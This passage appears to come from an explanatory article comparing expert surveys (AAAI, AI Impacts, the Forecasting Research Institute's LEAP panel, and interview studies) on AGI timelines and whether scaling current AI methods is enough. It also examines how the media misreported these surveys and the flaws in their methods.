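Many reports reworded the survey's question about "current AI approaches" in ways that changed its meaning. Live Science replaced the phrase with language models, as did The Decoder in its headline, though the article itself referred to existing AI systems. RTInsights wrote that most respondents doubted "the current technology of large language models". TechSpot described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current AI models, and Brodsky presented the result as a judgment that "deep learning alone" would not be enough. Fortune kept close to the original phrase but used the result to support Yann LeCun's remark about scaling up language models.

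Most respondents probably had language models in mind, since those were attracting most of the money and attention. But a respondent who counted LeCun's alternative systems as a current approach, and expected them to reach AGI with enough computing power, should have disagreed with the survey's majority and agreed with the headline in The Decoder.

News coverage also tended to turn "unlikely" into a more definite claim. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that 76% said scaling up current approaches "will not be sufficient". It attributed the view to "a panel of hundreds", combining the 24-member panel with the 475 survey respondents. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* gave the survey's wording correctly, but its headline called the investment a "dead end". Respondents gave no opinion on the investment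 when they answered the scaling question, and a technology can repay its cost even if it falls far short of AGI.

RTInsights interpreted the same survey as showing "cautious optimism". That was closer to the panel's own summary of the AGI answers, a "cautious yet forward-moving approach", which Gizmodo quotes.

Several outlets supplied the missing definition of AGI. Landymore wrote that AGI "matches or surpasses human cognition". Live Science described it as the point at which machines "can learn as effectively, or better, than humans", which covers a machine's ability to learn but not what it already knows or can do. Readers of the two articles could reasonably have formed different ideas of what the experts had ruled out.

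TechSpot wrote that the survey revealed "a growing skepticism", and Brodsky used almost the same phrase. But the survey could not show that scepticism was growing, because the AAAI had no earlier figure to compare with its 76%. The closest comparison is the 2022 survey of language researchers, in which 83% rejected the statement that scaling existing techniques would be enough for their field. That percentage is higher than the AAAI's, but the questions and respondents were too different to show whether scepticism had grown or shrunk.

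Live Science also connected unrelated results. After describing the cost of scaling and the success of DeepSeek's cheaper models, it wrote that "for these reasons" 79% of respondents thought perceptions of AI did not match reality. The 79% came from the questions on hype, which only 36% of respondents answered, and the item on perceptions did not ask for reasons.

Later accounts also changed the result on symbolic AI. Scientific American wrote that the AAAI had asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, and that "the vast majority said no". RTInsights put the share holding this opinion at 84%, without saying which question the figure came from. The reasoning chapter's question was about human-level reasoning, which is one part of intelligence, and "the vast majority" overstates 61.8%. If the 84% is the share who thought a system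 would need any symbolic component at all, it supports a much weaker claim than the one about half.

### What panel members said afterwards

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a member of the panel, told Live Science that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after the release of GPT-4. He argued that companies had invested too much to admit a mistake, so "all they can do is double down".

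Russell's technical argument was that the large "feedforward circuits" trained in all current approaches are a poor way to represent concepts. In these circuits, signals pass from input to output through a fixed series of steps and never loop back. His argument can be illustrated with the board game Go, in which a player captures a chain of connected stones by surrounding it. A short program can follow a chain of any length from stone to stone until it ends. A circuit without loops has no general way to repeat a step until the chain ends, so it needs parts for many different lengths and shapes. It will therefore be enormous, need a vast number of examples, and still have gaps where those ran out. Russell's evidence was that ordinary players can easily beat Go programs that are supposed to be superhuman.

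Russell's argument would explain both why larger models keep improving and why they might never be reliable, since a bigger circuit covers more cases without representing the rule behind them. It is less clear how far the argument applies to reasoning models. These write out their steps and read them back before continuing, so the circuit runs repeatedly on its own output in a kind of loop. A defender of current approaches could say that this loop supplies what Russell finds missing. Russell could answer that the concepts are still represented by the same sort of circuit, with the same gaps.

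Live Science took the absence of GPT-5 as one sign that progress had stalled. OpenAI released GPT-5 later that year.

Rossi's doubts were closer to the survey's result on symbolic AI. She told Brodsky that some models could solve mathematics problems at Olympiad gold-medal level but fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. She saw this inconsistency as a limit of deep learning and hoped to combine neural networks with explicit rules. In an IBM project called "Thinking Fast and Slow", for example, a language model might propose an answer and a symbolic component would check whether it made logical sense. Rossi therefore had a professional stake in the hybrid approach. Many of the panel's critics of scaling had a similar stake in some alternative, and company researchers have one in scaling.

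Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University was more hopeful about the business than Russell was. He expected many young companies to fail but some to be "wildly successful", and said that big technological advances in the past had taken 10 to 20 years to show large returns.

Russell also discussed AGI with two other panel members, Holger Hoos and Eric Horvitz, in an AAAI video that the website AIhub posted on 12 December 2025. But the conversation probably took place that spring, because it was the first in a series and UMBC's *AAAI webinar* lists the AAAI's second online session, on hype, for 19 June.

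Among the panel members who spoke to reporters, Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia came closest to doubting the respondents' judgment. He told Gizmodo that most people, including most AI researchers, underestimate the best AI systems, and that perceptions lag "about a year or two behind the technology". Brooks, in the same article, worried that the public accepts too much of the hype. Both could have disagreed, for opposite reasons, that perceptions of AI match reality, and the survey would have counted their answers together. If Kautz is right about his colleagues, some of those who doubted scaling in 2025 were judging the models of 2023 or 2024.

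## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors

The best-known estimates of when human-level AI will arrive come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey has questions about timing but none about whether scaling current methods will be enough, so readers have to infer what respondents think about scaling.

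The latest results AI Impacts had published by mid-2026 are from October 2023, eleven months before OpenAI released o1. In June 2026, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the 2024 results as "coming soon", and earlier that year Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts. There are newer polls on other subjects, such as one reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

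### How AI Impacts runs the survey

AI Impacts writes individually to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four more venues, including the AAAI's conference. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

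The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about topics such as the dangers of AI would have no special reason to take part. AI Impacts first offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50 for the questionnaire, which took a median of 16 minutes.

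No respondent saw all the questions. AI Impacts randomly assigned most of them to a fraction of the respondents so that it could cover more topics and test different wordings. Two large, randomly chosen groups should hold much the same opinions, so if they give very different answers to two versions of a question, the cause is almost certainly the wording.

### The people who did not answer

A 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis that found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but based on it, they expected only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

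Of the researchers invited, 85% did not reply. To see how they differed from those who did, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

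Underrepresenting a group skews the results only if its members think differently from other respondents. Citations and years in the field had no significant effect on when respondents expected human-level AI, but region did. People who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a higher response rate from Asia would probably have made the published date slightly earlier.

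This kind of check can miss differences in opinion, since two researchers of the same age, country and employer can disagree about AI, and the one who thinks forecasting is silly may not respond. Indirect evidence suggests that this did not matter much. Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, which is too few to settle the matter. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

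### The dates

AI Impacts asks about two milestones. The first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is much more demanding than the one Müller and Bostrom gave for the same term. The second milestone, full automation of labour, is reached when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, even if nobody had yet put them to use.

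| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023 the HLMI dates rested on 1,714 people's answers and the full automation dates on 774.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that rises from zero toward certainty, to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, but this does not mean that half of the researchers expected HLMI by then. If half had been certain that it would come within five years, and the rest certain that it was more than a century away, the average would have reached 50% by 2028. Individual answers did vary enormously. The choice of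 method is open to debate, and Tom Adamczewski wrote a report for AI Impacts (2024) on how best to analyse such forecasts.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years closer, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds. Adding four venues does not explain the change, because in 2023 authors from the two original conferences gave an HLMI date within about three months of the one given by the others.

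Forecasts for specific tasks changed little. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of the tasks they moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move earlier. Still, respondents seem to have changed their minds far more about general AI than about specific tasks.

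### A gap of 70 years

In 2023, respondents put the full automation of occupations 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was larger in 2016 and 2022. The gap is puzzling because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't do. The software assigned the two milestones at random, so differences between the people who answered can't explain the gap.

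Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) considered several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents to the other question might have allowed for a war or some other disaster. To delay the date by 70 years, though, they would have to think that a very serious setback was quite likely.
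- The question about full automation came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made people more cautious.
- Respondents may have thought that occupations involve physical work and that "tasks" do not. But when they named an occupation that would hold out longest, the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science. None of the top five categories was a manual trade.
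- They may have given the date when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction not to. This is an easy mistake to make. Sarma and colleagues describe the full automation forecast as one that requires "economic deployment", which the question ruled out.

Respondents also gave later dates for single occupations. They expected machines to be able to replace surgeons and AI researchers only after HLMI, although HLMI by definition covers everything those workers do on the job. So the final question about all occupations cannot fully explain the later dates. People seem to think of a job as more than a set of tasks, perhaps because a job includes responsibility, judgment and dealing with the unexpected, while "task" suggests an item on a list.

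AI Impacts made a third estimate without asking about either milestone. It asked researchers how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they entered it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This slightly favours the earlier date, but the check is crude because nobody knows how many areas of AI must reach human level before machines can do everything.

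### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also asked the question in two forms. It asked half of the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half how likely HLMI was to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Respondents to the 2023 survey were randomly assigned to supply either dates or probabilities. Those who supplied dates forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and those who supplied probabilities forecast it within 34. Asking for dates also produced earlier forecasts in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question gives more accurate answers, so they weighted the two equally to get the published forecast of a 50% chance by 2047.

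This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, but it does not undermine the shift, because AI Impacts used both forms in both years. Among respondents who supplied dates, the 50% estimate moved about 12 years closer even after Grace and colleagues trimmed the extreme answers. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner than of when it will arrive.

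### What has driven progress

One set of questions relates more closely to scaling. AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, reduction in the cost of computing, work on making training datasets larger and more available, funding, and improvement in algorithms.

Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI progress the most, while less effort from researchers and less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. They thought all five factors mattered substantially. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues say that this fairly even spread "cuts against a common narrative" that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress. The final version of the paper moves these results to an appendix and omits that remark.

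The comparison is also uneven. For four of the ingredients, respondents imagined half as much, but for computing they imagined that costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale, a wording that AI Impacts kept from earlier rounds. If computing had actually become 100 times cheaper, half of that fall would make it only 10 times cheaper, so a developer with the same budget would have had a tenth of the computing power. That is a much larger cut than losing half of the researchers, so it is unsurprising that computing came top. Many people also answered 0% or 100%, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that these respondents had misunderstood the question.

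Even a clear result would leave open whether scaling current methods is enough to produce general AI, because it would be about past progress. A researcher could believe that cheap computing drove most of the last decade's progress and still think the next stage needs a new idea. Another could credit mostly algorithms and think the field now has all the algorithms it needs.

### From dates to scaling

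The timing answers do contain some information about scaling, though only at the near end. HLMI could arrive by 2027 in two ways, so

P(HLMI by 2027) = P(current methods get there by 2027) + P(new methods get there first, by 2027)

In late 2023, respondents gave an average forecast of 10% that AI would be able to do every kind of human work by 2027. For a fundamentally new method to achieve this, someone would have to invent it, make it work at scale, and apply it to all human work, including physical work, in about four years. By comparison, a decade passed between AlexNet and ChatGPT. If respondents gave new methods a 2% chance of succeeding by 2027, the other 8% would reflect a belief that the methods of 2023 might be enough.

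One of this argument's weak points is that "current methods" is ambiguous. OpenAI released o1 within a year of the survey, and a respondent who foresaw something like it could have counted it as a new method or as a modest addition to the old ones. If it was new, then new methods can arrive quickly, and their share of the 10% may not be small.

The 10% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Respondents who supplied probabilities gave none for dates before 2033, so their part of the 2027 figure comes entirely from the fitted curves. The forecast from respondents who considered occupations does not reach 10% until 2037. If the two milestones are almost the same, those answers imply a much smaller chance by 2027, and so a much smaller minimum for current methods.

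The 2023 survey still supports a rough lower limit, since the average respondent probably gave current methods at least a few percent chance of producing HLMI very soon. The average chance they gave to current methods ever producing it could be far higher, because someone certain that scaling would work by 2060 might have given it almost no chance of working by 2027. This lower limit is also consistent with the AAAI's 76%. A researcher who gave scaling an 8% chance of success by 2027 and another 10% after that could still have told the AAAI that success was "unlikely".

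The 50% forecast for 2047 doesn't support such an inference, because 24 years is long enough for new methods to appear and mature. Respondents could divide the 50% between current and new methods in almost any way. One might give current methods 45 points and new ones 5, and another might do the reverse. AI Impacts would record the same forecast for both, even though they disagree sharply about scaling.

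The 13-year shift is ambiguous for the same reason. Researchers who had just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have decided that existing methods would go further than they had thought. But they had also seen a lot of money and talented people enter the field, which could bring the next breakthrough forward. A change of view about current methods should be easiest to see in the nearest forecasts, but the date for a 10% chance of HLMI came forward by only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

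## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025–2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It plans to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years. AI Impacts, by contrast, draws up a new list of researchers for each round, so part of any change in its forecasts could come from a change in who answers. In April and May 2026, the institute asked LEAP members when AGI would arrive and what would enable or block it.

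### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted experts policymakers were likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency.

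"Expert" therefore has a broader meaning here than in the earlier surveys. Fewer than half of the 339 panelists are computer scientists or work in the AI industry, and Murphy and colleagues weight the four fields equally, so economists and policy specialists account for half the weight in every result. This mattered little in the panel's first three surveys because differences between the fields were small and rarely statistically significant.

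Murphy and colleagues drew up lists of candidates in each field, and few of the people on them ended up taking part.

| Field | Names on the lists | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

That makes 280 people, about 7% of the names. The other 59 experts probably came mostly through recommendations, since people on the lists could suggest colleagues. (The institute later sorted everyone by current employer, which is why the totals for each field differ from those above.)

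So few people took part that non-response bias is a serious worry, and two imbalances stood out. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of the people the institute set out to represent but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, made up 14% of the target group and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for both by weighting the answers, so that an employee of a leading company counted about twice and someone with ties to the movement less than half. This barely changed the main results. But weighting works only if the company employees who joined think like those who declined, and nobody knows whether they do.

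Panel members put in more effort than most survey respondents. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with 16 minutes for AI Impacts' 2023 questionnaire. Members also wrote explanations to go with their numbers. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy.

### Going back to the same people

Suppose a pollster asks 100 researchers when AGI will arrive, asks 100 others a year later, and gets an average of 2050 both times. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, but half the field may have moved their forecasts ten years earlier and the other half ten years later. Or the field may have become more hopeful while the second poll happened to reach more sceptics. The pollster could tell these cases apart by asking the same 100 people both times.

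The panel also builds up a record of its members' accuracy. Forecasts about 2050 can't be scored for decades, but the institute mixes such questions with others that will have answers within months. It plans to test whether people who do well on the short-term questions have different expectations about the distant future. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that in some early results AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, though superforecasters did worse.

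The method has its own drawbacks. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. Anyone who left because they were disgusted by the hype or thought the questions too timid no longer affects the results. Members can also compare their forecasts with everyone else's once the institute publishes them. This may make them better forecasters, but it may also pull them toward the average, which would gradually make the panel look more united than the wider field.

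### When the panel expects AGI

The eighth survey, Wave 8, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than about nine-tenths of their colleagues, by the standards of 2025) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
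- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this demanding. A system would not count if it beat excellent lawyers, programmers and accountants but fell short of excellent schoolteachers at planning lessons and marking essays.

The institute then asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this would happen before 2100, experts gave median forecasts of a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, but their median date was slightly earlier, 2047.

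The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so the full forecast for AGI by 2050 is lower than 50%. Multiplying 50% by 80% puts it at roughly 40%.

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the person who gave the median probability may not be the person who gave the median date.

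AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, about ten years earlier than the LEAP date, even though HLMI is in some ways harder to reach. It includes physical work, allows no exceptions, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's definition is stricter in other respects, because the system must be on sale and outperform someone near the top of each profession. The LEAP question also mentions occupations, and respondents to AI Impacts' surveys gave far later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Because the definitions, the wording and the mix of experts all differ, the two surveys cannot show whether researchers became more cautious between 2023 and 2026.

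Members also have to forecast when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. A member who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for another five years should answer 2050. Researchers' disagreement about OpenAI's Astra makes such a delay plausible. The institute probably won't still be polling the panel in 2090, so for the later dates members presumably imagined what experts like them would say.

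Even if we subtract a few years for slow recognition, the median date is much later than the heads of AI companies have suggested. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's January 2025 prediction that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

Another Wave 8 forecast suggests where the experts expect progress to slow. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gives models software tasks and records how long each takes a human expert. The median expert expected a model to succeed on 80% of tasks of eight hours or more by 2030. So the typical panel member expects AI to handle a programmer's full day of work fairly reliably within four years, but expects AGI about two decades after that.

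The two forecasts are consistent. Software is unusually easy to check, which helps with training, and a model can succeed on 80% of day-long tasks while being very bad at running a year-long project. But the panel probably doesn't share Amodei's hope that coding models will soon help to build better models, since it put 20 years between the milestones.

### What would enable or block it

Like AI Impacts' dates, those dates don't show whether the experts think scaling current methods is enough. But in Wave 8 the institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is closer to that question than anything AI Impacts asked. Answers about chips or electricity would bear on whether scaling can continue, and answers about new algorithms on whether it is enough. Answers about training data could bear on either, because a shortage could reflect a limit on how much text exists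 or a weakness in methods that need so much of it. The institute's June 2026 summary of the wave mentions the question but gives none of the answers.

Some of the explanations that members wrote in 2025 hint at their views on scaling. One expert described being torn between a story in which AI is overhyped and "we'll run out of decent training data", and another in which people cling to the belief that intelligence is unique to their species while the evidence against it mounts. Two others disagreed about what progress since the release of ChatGPT implied. One did not think it justified expecting rapid progress in the next five years, while the other called it "qualitatively immense" and thought that highly autonomous systems could follow.

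A fourth expert argued that bottlenecks would slow AI's effects even if its abilities grew quickly. When one part of an economy speeds up, the parts that remain slow matter more. This argument is about AI's impact, so someone who accepts it can still think that scaling will produce AGI.

Murphy and colleagues chose these passages to illustrate the range of opinion, so the passages don't show how common each view is. The experts' forecasts also range widely. Across the questions in the first three waves that let experts express uncertainty, 51% of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a median date.

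After Wave 8 the institute turned to other subjects, first to catastrophes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and then to AI's possible benefits.

### How far opinion moved in nine months

In Wave 8, the institute repeated a question from Wave 1 (summer 2025) about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Responses used a ten-point scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is the rise of humans.

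Each member divided 100% among the levels, and the institute averaged each person's answer. It then compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, and did the same for members of the public.

| Group | Wave 1 average | Wave 8 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. Two one-off polls would have shown the small rise in the average, but not that almost as many people had become substantially less impressed as had become substantially more impressed.

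However, one point is a large change on this scale. A member who went from the equivalent of credit cards to the equivalent of electricity would count among the 74%. The level each expert thought most likely changed more, with the share choosing "technology of the century" rising from 38% to 53%. Many experts seem to have settled on electricity as the best comparison, and few went much beyond it.

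These results don't directly measure belief in scaling. AI could become as important as electricity without being AGI if businesses spent the next 14 years finding uses for systems not much better than today's. A panel member who became more confident in current methods would probably have moved up the scale, but so would a member who had only noticed how many people were using AI.

### Three scenarios for 2030

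The institute asked its most disputed question in Wave 1. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI's abilities by the end of 2030 and estimated the chance that the world would look most like each one. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario a 28% chance.

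The institute had actually asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress". Bouchard (2025), an online critic, gives this wording in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The members' answers were therefore forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

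The difference can be large. Suppose Maya gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she still expects 15% to choose "rapid", because experts disagree about what AI can do. Her best forecast of the vote is then

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

Published as a probability, her answer would make rapid progress look more than twice as likely as she thinks it is. (This assumes that the institute scores answers by squared error, under which an average over the possibilities is the best answer. A forum writer called titotal, who set out the problem in detail in December 2025, reports that it does.)

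Some respondents may have misread the question. It included three and a half pages of scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what members were supposed to predict. One superforecaster admitted to misreading it. The white paper described the question one way in the main text and another way in a footnote, so titotal argues that plenty of respondents probably confused the two versions as well. Some of the answers behind the 23% may therefore be probabilities, while others may be forecasts of a vote.

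The institute accepted the criticism of its wording, and by 2 December 2025 it had revised the paper to state that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. It still defended asking about the panel, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute a definite result to score. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper, pointed out that the paper had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that one bad question did not undermine the rest. In Wave 8, the institute avoided this confusion in its AGI question by asking for the probability of a single event, that more than half of the panel would agree.

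The correction does not address Bouchard's original objection that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song that listeners judge as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. Yet the paper's summary described slow progress as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". Someone who expected AI to stall completely in 2025 had no lower option to choose. By presenting this scenario as the slow end of the range, the institute may also have led everyone else to predict faster progress, an error known as anchoring.

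Bouchard goes too far in calling the slow scenario AGI or close to it, since people still make nearly all the scientific breakthroughs in it. The scenario's software abilities also soon looked modest. In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded on 80% of METR tasks that take an expert about three hours, and it succeeded half the time on even longer tasks. The scenario's robots support Bouchard's point better. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard noted that users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect reliable general household robots until mid-2032, and that an optimistic analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley expected them around 2035.

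A co-author of the paper replied on the forum that "best matching" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that some people had instead complained that AI had already reached that scenario. The first point is correct, but it means that the 28% for slow progress combines people who expected almost no progress with people who expected robots loading dishwashers. The second shows that experts disagreed about what AI could do even in 2025, so two of them could have chosen different scenarios while expecting the same future. To measure any anchoring, the institute would have to give part of the panel a version with a true standstill as its slowest scenario. The co-author said that LEAP would include experiments on framing.

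## Academic and industry researchers compared

Academics greatly outnumbered corporate researchers in the AAAI survey. If the people who build the largest models are more confident in scaling than academics are, the 76% may reflect opinion in universities better than in the field as a whole.

"Industry" is a loose term. The head of a company that builds large models has to persuade investors, which the company's researchers rarely have to do. Many other industry researchers work for firms that have never trained a large language model. Company leaders, ordinary industry researchers and academics could easily hold three different sets of views.

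No survey has compared the three groups on whether scaling would produce AGI, so the available comparisons are about related questions. The AAAI asked the question but did not publish the answers by employer, and AI Impacts never asked it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts when AGI would arrive, but it reported their 2026 forecasts for all of them together.

### What the large surveys found

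In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that industry respondents were slightly more hopeful than academics about how high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would affect humanity. The median industry respondent gave an extremely good outcome a 12.75% chance, and the median academic gave it 10%. For an outcome that was merely good on balance, the medians were 30% and 25%. The median for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both groups.

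Grace and colleagues also checked whether respondents' backgrounds, including their employers, were linked to when they expected HLMI, and reported no gap between industry and academia. But they had background information on only 369 respondents, so they could have missed a moderate gap.

The LEAP panel allows a more direct test. Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists on every forecast where one direction clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 20 if the groups held identical views. Murphy and colleagues say this raises questions about the popular belief that AI company employees expect faster progress than other experts.

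Four groups form six pairs, however, so only about 68 of the 408 comparisons were between industry staff and computer scientists. The group labels are also imprecise. Of the 76 industry members, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip maker Nvidia, and grouping them with the other 56 could have obscured any distinctive views they held. Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 were professors, and some of the others worked at research institutes outside universities.

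The results barely changed when Murphy and colleagues doubled the weight of staff at leading AI companies from 8% of the panel to 16%, but this does not show that those staff agree with the rest of the panel. Even if they gave some outcome a probability 30 points higher than everyone else did, doubling their share would raise the panel's average by only about 2.4 points.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy specialists and 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, much as LEAP had, and usually combined the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". Both the experts and the economists considered rapid progress the least likely of the three. A quarter of the experts gave slow progress a chance of 16.5% or less, and another quarter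 gave it 60% or more. Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. The academics in this study were economists, though, so it can't show what academic AI researchers think.

### Interviews with company staff

A gap does appear in interviews that distinguish people at frontier companies, which build the most capable models, from other researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students). The other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

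Field and colleagues asked whether there was already a fairly clear path to AI that could automate AI research, or whether large obstacles remained. Most of the company staff saw a clear path and thought incremental improvements would be enough. Academics were more likely to think that a conceptual breakthrough would have to come first. One PhD student, for example, did not think current language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field. Such ideas are hard to recognise in advance, so it is hard to train a model to produce them.

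This is close to asking whether scaling is enough, but the goal is narrower than AGI. A researcher could believe that scaling will produce an automated AI researcher, which will then have to invent the new methods needed for AGI. That person would see the clear path described in the interview and could still agree with the 76% in the AAAI survey.

Some researchers did not fit the division between academia and industry. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, which he pictured as an enormous search through possible settings for training a model. A researcher at a frontier company thought a shortage of data might limit how far AI could improve itself. Fifteen of the 25 researchers, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, often expecting the ideas to be the harder part.

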